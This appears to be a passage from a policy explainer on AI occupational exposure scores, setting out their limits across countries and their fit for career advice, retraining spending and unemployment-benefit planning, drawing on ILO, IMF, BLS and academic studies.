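The International Labour Organization treats exposure scores as early warnings. Its brief *Workers' exposure to AI* says governments should not use them to forecast job losses and should read them alongside data on employment, wages and firms' use of AI. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) divides exposed jobs by complementarity, its estimate of how likely AI is to support workers instead of replacing them. IMF slides (2024) classify 60% of jobs in advanced economies as exposed, with 27% having high complementarity and 33% low. In emerging markets, 16% of jobs are exposed with high complementarity and 24% with low.

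The IMF also uses exposure when it advises governments. In *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026) link the spread of AI skills to lower employment in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity. They recommend education and retraining where demand for new skills is strong, and helping firms use those skills where supply is strong. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have used exposure to estimate how much AI could add to productivity in the G7 economies.

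Lund and colleagues reported in June 2026 that research on which workers are at risk, and when, still mostly uses the 2023 scores, and that newer measures have attracted little attention outside the research community. BLS has since added two measures based on AI use, but it still relies heavily on the 2023 scores.

Exposure scores also come mostly from American descriptions of jobs, and a national average from one country can be badly wrong for another. Eloundou and colleagues' best-known figure is that 19% of US workers have at least half of their tasks exposed. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that office and knowledge work accounts for 61% of employment in the US, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique, where 73% of workers are in agriculture. The 19% figure would almost certainly be too high for India or Mozambique. Researchers have previously used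 Frey and Osborne's US probabilities to predict job losses in 40 developing countries.

Murugan and colleagues weighted each occupation's exposure by its share of jobs in each of 141 countries. They used an ILO index based on Polish task descriptions, for which 1,640 workers judged a sample of 2,861 tasks. Average exposure ranges from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. The weighting accounts for each country's mix of jobs but assumes that a clerk in Burundi does the same tasks as a clerk in Luxembourg. It also leaves out wages. The average white-collar wage in India is less than a quarter of the US level after adjusting for prices, so an Indian firm has less to gain from automating the same task.

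National average exposure scores predict which countries use AI more. A country whose average is 0.10 higher tends to have about 12 times as much use of Claude per person. However, the share of workers in white-collar jobs explains 91% of the variation in exposure between countries, so a government could probably predict AI use nearly as well from its own employment statistics.

A country's score can also miss risks from abroad. Tajikistan has below-average exposure, but Russia is highly exposed, and the money Tajik citizens send home from there equals 37% of Tajikistan's GDP. If those workers lost their jobs to AI, Tajik households would lose income, but the job losses wouldn't appear in Tajik employment figures.

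### Matching scores to decisions

An exposure score ranks occupations. Whether that is enough depends on what the government, or the person reading the score, has to decide.

| Decision | What it requires | What an exposure score can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Which career to choose | a ranking of particular occupations that will hold for decades, and whether jobs will grow or shrink | a rough ranking of broad groups, based on AI that is already out of date |
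| Where to send retraining money | a ranking of people or places for the next few years | part of the ranking |
| How large a safety net to plan | the number of people who will lose work, and when | neither |

### Career advice

BLS made its categories for career planning, which requires students to choose between particular occupations. But scores are much better at separating office work from manual work than at ranking office jobs, and they don't show whether jobs will grow or shrink. TechInformed reports that customer service representatives and web developers are both in the "very high" group, but BLS projects that by 2035 employment will fall by 5% for customer service representatives and rise by nearly 4% for web developers.

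The most common misreading of exposure scores is to treat exposure as job loss. College Transitions' *High-Exposure Careers That Are Declining* lists 30 careers with above-median exposure and projected declines in employment, and says that AI exposure "appears to be contributing to actual job losses" in them. But the figures are projections for 2034, so most of the losses haven't happened, and AI may not be the main cause. In its latest projections, BLS expects the number of telephone operators to fall by nearly 28% as companies use automated phone systems, and word processors and typists by 34%, partly because other workers do their own typing.

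People can just as easily misread a low score as a promise that a job is safe. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *US Job Market Visualizer*, a map of 342 occupations coloured by exposure. He told the AI model that scored them that AI has "essentially no impact on daily work" in the least exposed jobs, such as roofing. Karpathy calls the map a development tool and not a serious economic publication, but a student who saw a pale square for roofers could easily conclude that the job was safe.

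The ILO brief uses typewriter mechanics to show that low exposure doesn't always protect a job. No machine learned to repair typewriters, so the mechanics' exposure score would have been low, but they lost their work when offices switched to computers. Other hands-on jobs have better prospects. In *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, Nordqvist (2026) notes that BLS projects growing demand for electricians, home care aides and cooks up to 2035. He also expects software to take over paperwork and planning in manual jobs long before robots can do the physical work.

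A careers adviser could use the scores to start a conversation about which tasks in a job AI already does and what would be left. The projections are a better guide to the occupation's prospects, though they are often wrong for single occupations.

### Retraining money

A government with a fixed retraining budget has to decide whom to help first, and it can do that without knowing how many people AI will put out of work. Exposure alone is a poor guide, because many highly exposed workers would find new jobs fairly easily.

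*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) combines the 2023 ratings with an index of how well workers could cope with losing a job. The index covers their savings, age, how many of their skills they could use in growing occupations, and how densely populated their area is. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, including software developers, lawyers and financial managers. Another 6.1 million, about 86% of them women, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt, including office clerks, secretaries and receptionists.

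By this measure, a programme that spent the same amount on every highly exposed worker would give about 70% of its money to people who are relatively well placed to change jobs, and only 16% to the most vulnerable. Information about workers therefore changes the spending decision much more than slightly better exposure scores would.

Manning and colleagues count 37.1 million highly exposed workers, a quarter of the workforce, because they chose to look at the most exposed quarter. The number would have been about the same if AI had been half as capable. Route Fifty's *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds* (2026) describes these workers as "highly exposed to AI and so risk job loss". This treats a ranking as a count of people in danger, although Manning and colleagues state that exposure measures don't predict displacement.

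Their index gives everyone in an occupation the same score, although a 30-year-old in San Francisco with varied experience could probably find work sooner than a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small firm. It also relies mostly on evidence from local job losses, when other employers were still hiring. If AI reduced demand for secretaries, receptionists and office clerks at the same time, someone who lost one of these jobs couldn't easily move to another. The ILO brief makes a related point about accountants and paralegals, whose skills overlap with those of auditors and compliance staff. A retraining programme could send people into the occupations with the most displaced workers looking for jobs.

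Choosing places to help is harder than choosing occupations. The vulnerable group makes up between 2.4% and 6.9% of employment in each US metropolitan area, and its share is highest in small cities such as Laramie, Wyoming. Money sent only to those cities would miss most vulnerable workers, because larger cities have far more workers overall.

Governments that rely on an old ranking can also send money to the wrong places. AEI's *AI and American Dynamism* describes a 2019 study in which the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, warned that automation would mainly threaten routine work and so hit rural areas hardest. Generative AI proved best at the non-routine work of office staff, and Brookings later revised its view. A state that kept using the 2019 ranking would have directed help away from the office workers whose tasks chatbots can do. Robots may yet make the older ranking more relevant,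 which is a reason to keep a separate, dated score for each technology.

### The size of a safety net

To budget for unemployment benefits, a government has to estimate how many people will lose their jobs, when, and for how long. The cost can vary widely for the same exposure scores. If AI puts 1% of Manning and colleagues' 6.1 million vulnerable workers out of work in a year, and each receives $8,000 in benefits, the government pays about $490 million. If AI puts 10% of them out of work, it pays about $4.9 billion.

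*The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), a Senate HELP Committee report by Senator Bernie Sanders's staff, used task ratings to estimate how many jobs could be lost and when. The staff had ChatGPT predict from government job descriptions which tasks AI and automation could do, and concluded that these technologies could replace nearly 100 million US jobs in ten years. That figure included 89% of fast-food and counter workers (3,310,372 jobs) and 40% of home health aides, an occupation that BLS expects to grow.

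The staff acknowledged that nobody knows what will happen and called the result "one potential future". But the figure was given to the nearest job, which made it look precise, even though it came from multiplying an exact count of workers by a rough percentage from ChatGPT. The method doesn't account for what firms would pay for the technology, or whether customers would buy more if prices fell. The task descriptions also contain no information about speed, so the ten-year deadline doesn't come from them.

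Lund and colleagues recommend that governments plan for several scenarios and decide in advance what evidence would trigger each response. The IMF (2026) published a scenario-planning exercise on AI in April. A state might, for example, extend unemployment benefits if claims from highly exposed occupations rose much faster than other claims for six months. Exposure scores are useful for this because they only have to identify which occupations to watch, while the claims data show when any effect occurs and how large it is.

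California already has some of the data for such a rule. In July 2026, the state's Employment Development Department launched a tracker of unemployment claims by how exposed workers' occupations are to AI, according to its *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* reports that claims rose among highly exposed workers who were highly educated, worked in San Francisco, or worked in the technology sector. The tracker's makers caution that other changes in the economy could explain the rise.

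That caution matters much less to a benefits office than to a researcher, since people who lose their jobs need an income whatever the cause. A bigger problem is that claims data miss people who never get a first job. New graduates usually can't claim unemployment insurance because they have no earnings record. The clearest change in the US data so far is that firms have hired fewer young people in exposed occupations, and a trigger based only on claims could miss it.

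### Why use the scores now, and what to add to them

Equitable Growth, a US think tank, supports using exposure scores to target government help until better data exist, even though it says the scores "are not measurements; they are conjecture". The alternative is to wait for employment data, which come late and rarely show whether AI caused a change. A government that had used the 2023 ratings to decide which jobs to watch would have watched roughly the occupations where young workers' employment later fell, though not young workers in particular.

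The argument is strongest when mistakes do little harm. Adding an occupation to a survey unnecessarily wastes little, and a clerk who takes a free course but keeps the job still gains some skills. The argument is much weaker for decisions that are hard to undo, such as closing a college course because its graduates go into exposed jobs.

One proposed improvement is to combine several scores. Lund and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Frank, Ahn and Moro, which found that no single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a weighted combination of five sets of scores explained 29.8% of the variation between occupations. The weights favoured the most informative scores, so the combination may do less well on future data. BLS uses medians, which give no source extra weight for matching past unemployment. This makes its categories simpler, but it also means that nobody has adjusted them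 to predict anything.

Surveys can show where workers use AI. Bick and colleagues measure this by occupation and by task, and the St. Louis Fed, a branch of the US central bank, describes the pattern they found as widespread but shallow. Surveys can also show what workers want automated. In a study by Shao and colleagues, cited by Lund and colleagues, 1,500 workers rated 844 tasks and marked some that they didn't want automated even if AI could do them. Those answers will help predict adoption mainly in jobs where workers have some say over how they work.

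Employer records would fill the largest gap, because surveys of AI users miss workers whom AI has replaced. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*, a review of 28 widely cited studies, criticises research that relies only on AI companies' data and calls for more data from workers and from firms that adopt AI. Denmark has already linked workplaces' chatbot use to official records of pay and employment. A similar US dataset could show whether firms that adopt AI hire fewer beginners in each occupation than comparable firms that don't, without relying on an exposure score.
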